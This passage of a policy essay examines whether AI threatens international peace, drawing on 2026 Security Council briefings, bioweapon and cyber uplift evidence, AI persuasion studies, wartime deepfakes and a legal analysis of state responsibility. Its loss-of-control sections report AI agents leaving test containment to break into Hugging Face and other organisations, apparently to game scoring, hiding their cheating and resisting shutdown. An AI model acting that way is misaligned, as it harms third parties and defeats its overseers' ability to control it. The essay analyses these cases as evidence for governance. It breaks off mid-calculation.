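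A later document, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The developer compared an early version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, one participant's result was an outlier, and the task involved no laboratory work. The developer concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but a trial this small cannot support that conclusion because it can easily miss a real effect.

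Estimates of the danger from a model also depend on what it is compared with. A developer that compares its model with a rival's learns how much danger the release would add, given that the rival's model is already available. This is a sensible way to decide on one release, but it can hide a trend. If each of five successive models gave 20% more help than the one before, every developer could call its own contribution small, even though the total help would have grown to about two and a half times the original. Governments that want to know whether AI threatens peace need the total, which requires a comparison with people who have no AI.

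### Scientists, plots and designed viruses

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic said it had found about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts in 30 days and described five cases in detail, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The users in those five cases were working scientists. Anthropic said it could not be certain whether the people behind such research meant harm.

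One request concerned a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reported that the proposal had links to a military research institute, although it described the scientists as civilians. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu and how it adapts to mammals. Anthropic estimated that Claude gave only limited uplift, partly because its filters had blocked the researcher from its more capable models. Scientists do very similar work to prepare vaccines or anticipate a pandemic, so these cases are better evidence that intentions are hard to judge than that a weapons programme exists.

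The users fit a view that sceptics and worried experts can share, that AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which draws on a report in The Guardian, attributes this argument to Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London. She and other experts see organisations that already have laboratories as the more immediate danger. The same article describes a suspected plot in India to make the poison ricin. A doctor and others allegedly consulted chatbots and AI search tools, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

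Specialised biological models may matter more to such organisations than chatbots do. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI helped design complete virus genomes, and 16 of the designs produced viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that these viruses cannot infect people. Designing one that spreads among humans would be much harder, and confirming that it worked would require experiments.

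AI's contribution to chemical weapons looks smaller. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery program, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Brazil mentioned similar news "with alarm" at the 2023 Council meeting. But such molecules still have to be made, stored and released, and chemists already know highly lethal substances, including one that German scientists discovered in the 1930s and Aum Shinrikyo later used.

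The test of gravity is whether a path leads to war or similar harm across borders. A contagious biological weapon meets this test more clearly than any other misuse of AI. A ricin plot usually would not meet it, because ricin does not spread from person to person.

The test of dependence on AI is harder to apply. The Hong trial leaves open whether beginners depend on AI. For trained teams, the evidence is Anthropic's own judgment and a plausible mechanism, and no public trial has yet measured the effect. A state with a large weapons programme could manage without AI, as the Soviet Union did for decades. AI is therefore most likely to make a decisive difference to a small group of competent biologists.

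Existing rules cover much of the danger. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and Security Council resolution 1540 obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that states agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*. Such a ban would mostly repeat these obligations. His proposal for common standards for testing models would add more, because the treaties do not require a company to find out what its model can do before releasing it.

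### Cyberattack

Breaking into a well-run network takes skilled people and a lot of their time. AI can now do some of this work, and against many targets at once. This helps governments that already employ hundreds of hackers work faster, and it lets small groups attempt break-ins for which they could never have hired enough people.

In the best-known example, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people intervened at only four to six important points in each operation.

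Outside experts criticised Anthropic for publishing few details that others could check. The company said that the attackers relied mainly on ordinary, widely available hacking tools, and that Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. People also chose the targets and decided what to do with the results, so this case fits Polyanskiy's view that the danger lies with the user. AI changed how much work a few people could do.

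In its September 2026 report, Anthropic goes further and says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals, according to Scripps News. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's view that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Unlike outsiders, Anthropic can see how people use its models, but it sees only the attackers who use Claude and has little way of knowing how many would have managed without it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and could benefit from a reputation for powerful products and strict safety.

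Government testers provide more independent evidence. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. In September the Institute reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had not asked for this attack, which raises the separate problem of AI systems that exceed their instructions.

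These tests can show what a model could do for an attacker, but they measure uplift only indirectly because, unlike the Hong trial, they do not compare people who have AI with people who do not. The simulated company network also had no staff watching for intruders, so a model that succeeded there might fail against a bank with a good security team.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own model. On 1 September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The 2025 version of the framework reserved this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The classification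 is probably more than advertising, because OpenAI lost customers through these restrictions, although a company might also choose such a label to exaggerate its model's power.

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that it amounts to mass harm. The worst known cyberattacks needed no modern AI. In 2017 the WannaCry program disrupted hospitals across England and led them to cancel thousands of appointments. The NotPetya attack the same year, which Western governments blamed on Russia's military, spread far beyond Ukraine and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. Neither attack is known to have caused large numbers of deaths. After a criminal cyberattack on a London pathology company in 2024, a hospital trust found that delayed blood test results had contributed to one patient's death.

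But this record may partly reflect restraint. Governments with the ability to damage power grids have mostly not used it on a large scale in peacetime, perhaps because they fear retaliation. A small group that wants chaos has less to lose. If AI gives that group abilities that only governments once had, the lack of past disasters is a poor guide to future risk.

### The gain to defenders

Defenders gain from AI too. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the company that wrote the software, which can then repair it for every customer at once. Unlike most outsiders, the company also has the original code and can search it before release. Delangue said of the attack by OpenAI's agents: "We were attacked by AI but, more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI."

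But a repair only helps those who install it, and many hospitals and power companies run old equipment that they cannot easily update or switch off. If AI cuts the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from weeks to hours, and a hospital still takes months to install the repair, the attacker benefits first. Over several years, as companies use AI to fix flaws in their code, the balance could move towards defenders. Countries with few security specialists would probably be the last to benefit.

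Access to the best models also matters. According to dpa-AFX, Delangue called the "asymmetry of powerful AI" the biggest risk, including the asymmetry between attackers and defenders, and argued that openly available models were important tools for reducing it. His company earns money from hosting such models, and attackers can download them too. But his complaint about restrictions has some merit, because a rule that keeps a model from attackers can also keep it from a hospital's security team. That is one reason OpenAI planned to offer selected defenders wider access.

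An attack would be grave enough to threaten international peace and security if it killed many people abroad or led the victim to retaliate with force. Computer espionage does not meet that standard, however widespread it is.

How much AI matters to such an attack depends on the attacker. Intelligence services could already damage a power grid without it, as Russian hackers did in Ukraine in 2015, so AI mostly makes their work cheaper and faster. It could make an attack possible for a lone attacker or a small gang. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for biological weapons, because real cyberattacks, like the simulated ones, take place mostly on computers.

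The UN Charter already covers attacks that governments order, and national hacking laws cover attacks by criminals. These rules often fail because the victim cannot quickly prove who was responsible, and AI could make proof harder if it lets individuals mount operations that look like a state's work. A government might then retaliate against the wrong country. A shared way to investigate serious attacks would be more useful than another general prohibition.

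### Disinformation

Propagandists can use AI to make fake images, voices and videos that seem to record real events. They can also use it to argue with people in one-on-one conversations, for far less than human campaigners would cost.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how good AI is at such conversations. In the main experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who could prepare and compete for cash prizes. The table shows how many points each group shifted people's views, compared with a neutral chat, and how much larger AI's effect was.

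| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion and other elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

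AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When the researchers made it reply as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a propagandist could use AI to persuade them with false claims.

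*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which facts also mattered more than tailoring a message to its reader, although at least one study found that tailoring helped considerably. AI's ability to supply endless arguments may therefore be more important than the commonly feared ability to tailor propaganda to each person's weaknesses.

Most of the persuasive effect did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid. Most people will not spend 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger's chatbot, and people in a war zone may care more about who controls their town than about good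 arguments.

### AI-made falsehoods in wars

In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television station's website. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, the government had warned the public to expect something like it, and Zelensky quickly responded with a real one. There is no sign that any soldiers surrendered because of the fake.

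Better fakes have since appeared in several conflicts. In 2023 the BBC reported that someone had used AI to imitate the voice of Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's former president, in recordings that spread on TikTok during the country's civil war. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news organisations reported it as real. The following month, during the war between Israel and Iran, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos it investigated had more than 100 million views in total.

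None of these fakes is known to have changed the course of a conflict. The India–Pakistan video is the most worrying, because it faked an official's statement about combat losses while two nuclear-armed states were fighting. Yet they agreed to a ceasefire within days. In each of these wars, governments also had better sources than social media, such as radar, satellites and their own officers.

A view count is weak evidence of harm. Many people who watch a fake video of a missile strike already support one side, and some watch for entertainment. But a lack of proof of harm is limited reassurance, because the effects would be hard to trace. An investigator would have to separate the effect of one false video from that of the real deaths, old grievances and ordinary lies around it. Fakes can also do harm without persuading anyone, because when people know how easily AI can forge a video, a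 commander can dismiss genuine footage of a massacre as fake.

Falsehoods spread without AI have helped cause mass violence. In Rwanda in 1994, radio broadcasts urged listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott later estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the genocide. A false report can also reach the highest level of government without sophisticated forgery. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read a made-up news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons, and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was false, and nothing further happened.

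These cases are good evidence that disinformation can pass the test of gravity, and equally good evidence that it often does not depend on AI. The Rwandan broadcasters needed a radio station, an audience and a government that wanted people killed. A militia with those advantages would be about as dangerous whether or not it used AI to write its scripts.

The main exception could be scale, since a government could now cheaply hold millions of conversations in a neighbouring country's languages. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give this some support. But a shift of a few points on a questionnaire is far from violence, and no documented case connects the two. On present evidence, disinformation depends less clearly on AI than small groups' cyberattacks do.

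The Genocide Convention already bans direct and public incitement to genocide, and a UN tribunal convicted people who had run the Rwandan radio station. But the laws of war allow armies to deceive each other in many ways, and governments disagree deeply about which other falsehoods they should suppress. At the 2023 meeting, the United Arab Emirates wanted mechanisms to stop AI tools from promoting hatred and false information, while the United States warned governments not to use AI to censor people. Switzerland suggested using AI to detect false stories and hate speech. UN missions could use it to detect rumours about their own work without asking the Council to decide what is true.

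## Can AI systems acting without authorisation endanger peace?

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside what their operators authorised, in ways the operators cannot readily stop. A terrorist or general who misuses AI has decided to attack someone, but when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter, there may have been no such decision. This danger has no close parallel in older technologies, and Bengio and Amodei both raised it with the Security Council in September 2026.

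### What Bengio and Amodei told the Council

Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, built his case on what AI agents had already done that year. He said they had taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents from leading companies have acted against instructions, left their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating.
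2. The companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, but offer no convincing technical solution.
3. They are racing to make the systems more powerful, which increases the risks.
4. No country can contain such a danger alone, and it does not stop at borders.
5. Therefore all states should agree that nobody may develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

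The events of 2026 support Bengio's claim that agents have disobeyed instructions. They give much less support to the idea that this could threaten peace, because the resulting harm has so far been small. Bengio acknowledged that the future was "uncertain and debated" and based this part of his case on how severe the risks could be. In an interview a week earlier, which appeared in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called the destruction of humanity an extreme outcome. He said a less extreme one, such as the shutdown of a banking system, would still be very serious.

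Amodei relied more on the speed of progress. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that AI could barely write a line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at Anthropic. If that trend held for another year or two, he expected the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a data center". He thought the risk of models advancing beyond their developers' control was serious enough for the Council, not only for economic or technology ministries. His argument extrapolates from a trend, so anyone who doubts that the trend will continue can reject it without disputing any of the incidents.

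Sam Altman agreed that "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reported that he also told developers not to build systems whose safety they could not adequately assure.

AI systems that improve themselves could also escape human direction, according to warnings that Reuters described as the background to the meeting, in a report republished as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Bengio did not make this claim in his speech. Amodei had come closer to it in an essay on 12 September, where he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

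An AI system capable of AI research could help build a better successor, which could then do the research faster. If the first generation took a year to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into two years. People would not have time to check each system before the next one arrived, and a flaw in one system's aims might pass to its successors. But research also needs computer chips and experiments, which may not speed up at the same rate.

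In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil-society groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue it unless they can do so safely. None of the known break-ins of 2026 appears to have involved a system that was improving itself, so the case for taking loss of control seriously does not depend on the forecast that AI systems will improve themselves.

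### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, an American company. In July, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company's timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

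METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For at least four days, the victim knew about the attack while the company running the agents did not know it was responsible.

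The Australian case matters more to relations between states, because an American company's agent entered a foreign government's system. On 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June and accessed public and non-public files, The Indian Express reported. The website was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of the intrusion about three months after it happened. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that programmers use to download shared code.

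Tests of models from Anthropic, Google and Meta led to similar break-ins. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. A Google Gemini model hacked three websites on its own during a cybersecurity test, according to Mint's *AI safety crisis reaches UN*.

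None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone or stopped an essential service. The reported harm was intrusions, exposed files, unwanted software and the work of finding out what had happened.

### Whose act is it?

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on when states are responsible for wrongful acts. Courts treat much of their content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its obligations.

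International law usually attributes a private company's conduct to a state only if the company exercises governmental authority, the state instructs, directs or controls the conduct, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The standard for control is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of the laws of war, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of those operations. No public evidence suggests that the American government directed an agent into an Australian website, so the intrusion was almost certainly not an American act in law.

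A state is responsible for its officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Commission wrote this rule with people in mind, but a government could hardly escape it by having its army or intelligence service use an AI agent instead of a person.

A state has a duty of diligence even when an act is not its own. The leading case is Corfu Channel, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. It said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

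This rule would help a country that cannot prove who sent an AI agent, but it depends on what the home state knew. If OpenAI needed days to discover what its agents had done, the American government probably knew no sooner. Ignorance will be a weaker excuse after the summer of 2026, because any government with frontier developers on its territory can now foresee such break-ins, and a court might ask what precautions it took.

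Governments also disagree over whether the duty applies to computer networks. France said in 2019 that it did, while the United Kingdom said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific rule of this kind for cyberspace.

Space law is much clearer. A 1972 convention, which has no counterpart for AI agents, makes a state liable for any damage on the ground caused by an object it launches into space, whether or not anyone was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

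### How an accident could look like an attack

A government under attack must decide what happened before lawyers can settle who was responsible. Guterres warned in December 2024 that an AI arms race "creates fertile ground for misunderstanding, miscalculation and mistakes" (*Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*).

Such mistakes happened before AI agents existed. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli hacker.

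Suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, have moved troops to their border. A company in A is testing an AI agent. The agent leaves the test environment, enters the network of B's main payments company to look for something useful for its task, and damages essential files. Card payments stop across B, and drivers cannot buy fuel. Within hours, B's investigators trace the intrusion to a data centre in A.

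B's ministers would probably conclude, reasonably given what they knew, that A had attacked them. Suppose they had put the chance that A would attack the payments system that week at 20%, and the chance that a stray agent from A would disable it at 1%. If those are the only two explanations for the failure, the probability that it was a deliberate attack is 20/21, or about 95%. In a quiet year, they might have put the weekly chance of an attack at 0.5%, and the same calculation would give only 33%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an accident is more likely to be mistaken for an attack during a crisis than in peacetime.

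A's government denies any involvement. It is telling the truth, because the company has not yet noticed that its agent is missing, but a guilty government would deny it too. B then disables the computers at A's largest port. A's leaders believe they have done nothing, so they see an unprovoked attack on a port that supplies their army.

The law would give B little support. A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has committed a wrongful act, and it bears the risk of being wrong. Armed force in self-defence requires an armed attack, and a payments failure that kills nobody would probably not qualify. In its 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice considered whether the earlier incidents had been aimed specifically at the United States, and a stray agent is not aimed at any country. But these rules can restrain B only if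 its ministers suspect an accident.

A could also attack on purpose and blame an AI agent acting without authorisation. Few governments would have believed this excuse before 2026, but recent incidents have made it plausible. B therefore has less reason to trust the explanation, even when it is true, unless outsiders can examine the company's records.

The other difficulty is that a developer may take too long to identify its agents as the source of an attack. OpenAI took four days to identify its agents after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as long as the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted in May 2025. A notification system like the one the United States and China have discussed would help only if the developer had already found the problem.

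Governments sometimes tolerate such accidents. In March 2022 India mistakenly fired a missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it until two days later. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. However, the missile killed nobody, and the two countries were not in a crisis at the time.

### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept that every reported incident happened and still see only failures of ordinary computer security. The Hugging Face attack began in a hacking test, and Anthropic's cases came from tests that it had set up wrongly. On this view, a company told software to break into computers without making sure that it could reach only the intended ones. The remedy would be for engineers to isolate tests properly.

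Software has exceeded its maker's intentions before. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that copied itself much faster than he had planned and disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. The incident led to his criminal conviction and to better cooperation among security experts, but it did not threaten peace.

Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, told the Council that the incident had shown how AI can stoke public fear, especially through "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery", according to dpa-AFX. Words such as "escape" and "cheat" do suggest human intent where the cause may be a badly specified task. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but his criticism of alarm is particularly credible because he argued against fear despite having good reason to be angry with OpenAI.

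Forecasts of runaway systems are even easier to dispute. Mint reports that Amodei wrote in September that agents could become capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months. His timeframe is easy to check, but it is less clear what would count as taking over the internet. Experts disagree widely about severe risks. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, rejects calls to pause development, and Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI.

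### The reply

The scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs offers the best answer to the claim that these were only configuration errors. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio said three conditions could lead to it: a goal that differs from what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three were present in the Hugging Face attack.

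Isolating tests better would change the test environment but not the agents. The panel argues that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, an agent with legitimate internet access could also misbehave in ordinary use, and customers often buy agents because they can act online. The panel also warns that today's safeguards may stop working once agents can understand them and plan around them.

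Morris's program is only a partial precedent. It used a few fixed methods, so administrators could stop it by blocking them. An agent that fails with one method can try another, and hundreds of agents can share what they learn. Several companies also had similar break-ins within a few months, which suggests a common cause, though part of that cause may be that they all run similar tests.

Other evidence is weaker than it sounds. Rudaw reports that the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, but engineers cannot guarantee that an aircraft will never crash either. It also reports that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, which is more worrying, though how much it matters depends on how artificial the experiments were.

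It is also unclear how common such failures are. Ten break-ins in a hundred tests would be much more serious than ten in a million. The sceptics describe the harm to date more accurately, but the panel better explains why it could grow as models become more capable.

### Gravity, dependence and existing rules

Like computer espionage, the known incidents fail the test of gravity. The hypothetical payments failure could pass it, because B might respond with force. Nothing that serious has happened, so the argument that these systems threaten peace depends on what more capable agents could do.

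Loss of control passes the test of dependence more clearly than any form of misuse. If OpenAI had given the same task to 1,200 human employees, it is hard to imagine 700 of them attacking another company without anyone warning a manager. Ordinary software would not have looked for a new target on its own. Polyanskiy's argument that everything depends on the user is weakest here, because the users did not want the attacks, although they chose to run the tests.

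Existing rules do not address much of the risk from AI systems acting without authorisation. National hacking laws generally require intent, and governments disagree about a state's duty to prevent harmful online activity from its territory. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states agreed on a convention that requires them to notify any country that a nuclear accident could affect. No treaty requires similar notice when an AI agent could cause harm in another country.

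Bengio, Amodei and Delangue asked the Council for better incident reporting, and Australia has proposed making it mandatory to report some incidents domestically. In the crisis between A and B, the reporting deadline would matter most. A report that arrived within hours could stop B from retaliating, but one that took three months, as the public disclosure in Australia did, would come too late.

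## Are the risks too poorly understood to be a security matter yet?

When the Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, several members warned that governments knew too little about it. Polyanskiy gave the strongest warning, saying AI was at such an early stage that nobody had yet assessed its practical significance, let alone its effects on politics. He wanted experts to establish the nature and scale of the risks and the possible responses, and thought this work might take more than a year.

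According to the UN Security Council record, Brazil's ambassador said that even the best researchers could not assess the full scale of the challenges. He called for humility because governments did not even know what they did not know. Mozambique supported a treaty only if there was credible evidence of an existential risk. Kratsios was blunter in September 2026, saying "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express.

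### The case for waiting

These speakers did not all reach the same conclusion, but one can build a strong argument from what they said:

1. Governments cannot yet say which serious harms AI will cause, how likely they are, or what would prevent them.
2. Rules written in ignorance may miss the real danger and block useful work.
3. International rules are hard to repeal once they exist.
4. Research will soon reduce the ignorance at a modest cost.
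5. Therefore governments should study AI before they make international rules about it.

The second and third steps are well supported. When the European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them later. The Security Council would find such a correction harder, because if it imposed a measure without an end date, any permanent member could veto a later decision to lift it. Even Jack Clark, who wanted governments to do more, told the Council that regulation would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" and no way to measure what AI systems can do.

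The fourth step is much less certain, because research may be slow or inconclusive. The conclusion is also narrower than some governments would like, since it is a reason to delay rules but hardly a reason to avoid a discussion, which is one way for governments to learn.

Polyanskiy and Kratsios also applied the argument selectively. Polyanskiy said in the same speech that states should play a pivotal role in regulating AI, and Kratsios wanted countries to build their own capacity. If AI were too poorly understood to govern, national governments could not govern it either. One could reply that a single country can correct its mistakes faster than 193 countries acting together.

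Brazil and Mozambique wanted action even though the risks were poorly understood. Brazil wanted states to move quickly on rules for autonomous weapons, and gave a "very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction. Mozambique asked for data-protection laws and more sharing of knowledge with poorer countries, whether or not evidence of an existential risk appeared.

Others agreed that AI was poorly understood but drew the opposite conclusion. China told the Council in 2023 that AI involved many uncertainties, and that people must therefore be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". In July 2026 Guterres said that "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (United Nations press release, 2026). Kratsios said almost the same thing two months later, but Guterres was welcoming a scientific report that he thought provided this understanding, and he urged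 leaders to act without delay.

### Likelihood, mechanism and remedy

"We do not understand AI" can mean that nobody knows how likely a harm is, how it would come about, or what would prevent it.

A harm should not be ignored just because its likelihood is unknown. Few people know the chance that their house will burn down, but many buy insurance because the premium is small compared with the loss. A government that cannot tell whether the chance of a disaster is 0.5% or 5% has a similar reason to take cheap precautions, and a reason to find out more. There should at least be evidence that the harm could happen, because otherwise anyone could demand action by imagining a terrible enough disaster.

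It is hard to design a narrow rule against a harm without knowing how it would come about, but general measures, such as reporting incidents and testing models before release, are still possible. In 1854 the physician John Snow persuaded officials in London to remove the handle of a water pump that he blamed for a cholera outbreak. Most doctors did not yet accept that cholera spread through water, and nobody could have fully explained how the water caused disease, but Snow only had to know where the danger came from. However, if nobody can describe any path from AI to war or mass harm, the claim that AI has a specific link to war is weak.

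The best reason to delay binding rules is uncertainty about what would work. A limit on computing power would burden countries for no benefit if it did not prevent the harm. It would be more sensible to try measures on a small scale and observe the results.

Kratsios's remark is more convincing about remedies than about mechanisms, because regulators can often manage with knowledge of effects. They approved anaesthetics for decades without a full explanation of how the drugs cause unconsciousness, because trials showed what doses were safe. It is harder to learn the effects of AI through trials, because some models, unlike a patient's body, can recognise a test and change their answers.

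### Too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example of acting too late. In 1925, after several workers had died of lead poisoning, the US Surgeon General called a conference on the new fuel. A committee then found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study, but for decades the lead industry paid for most of the research. By the time governments began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, they had to change engines and refineries as well as the fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

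Two international scientific reports from 2026 describe much the same "evidence dilemma" about AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warned that acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts more weight on the danger of delay, because AI is developing faster than evidence about it can accumulate.

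Governments can lose the power to act once anyone can download a model. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. If researchers discovered a year later that the model helped people make weapons, a government could ban it, but copies already downloaded would still exist.

The precautionary principle is one answer to the dilemma. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is modest because the measures must still be worth their cost. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. Bengio's proposal to the Council in September 2026 resembles the stronger version, since developers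 would have to show that a system is safe before they train it.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulation creates risks too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations as a precaution and burned more coal instead. Economists later estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A ban on advanced AI could likewise delay a medicine or leave hospitals with weaker defences against hackers. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly through trial and error, which precaution prevents.

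Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Even Sunstein accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harms. The most useful precautions are probably those that governments can undo. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they could not rule out new diseases. The following year, at Asilomar in California, they replaced the pause with safety rules, which authorities relaxed as the feared harms failed to appear.

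### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show when waiting makes sense. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units, and a measure that costs 1 unit would halve the chance of it over the next ten years. Without the measure, the chance is either 5% or 0.5%, and experts consider the two equally likely.

If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 5, so halving it saves 2.5. After paying for the measure, governments are 1.5 better off. If the chance is 0.5%, the measure saves only 0.25 and leaves them 0.75 worse off. On average, acting now is worth (1.5 − 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.375.

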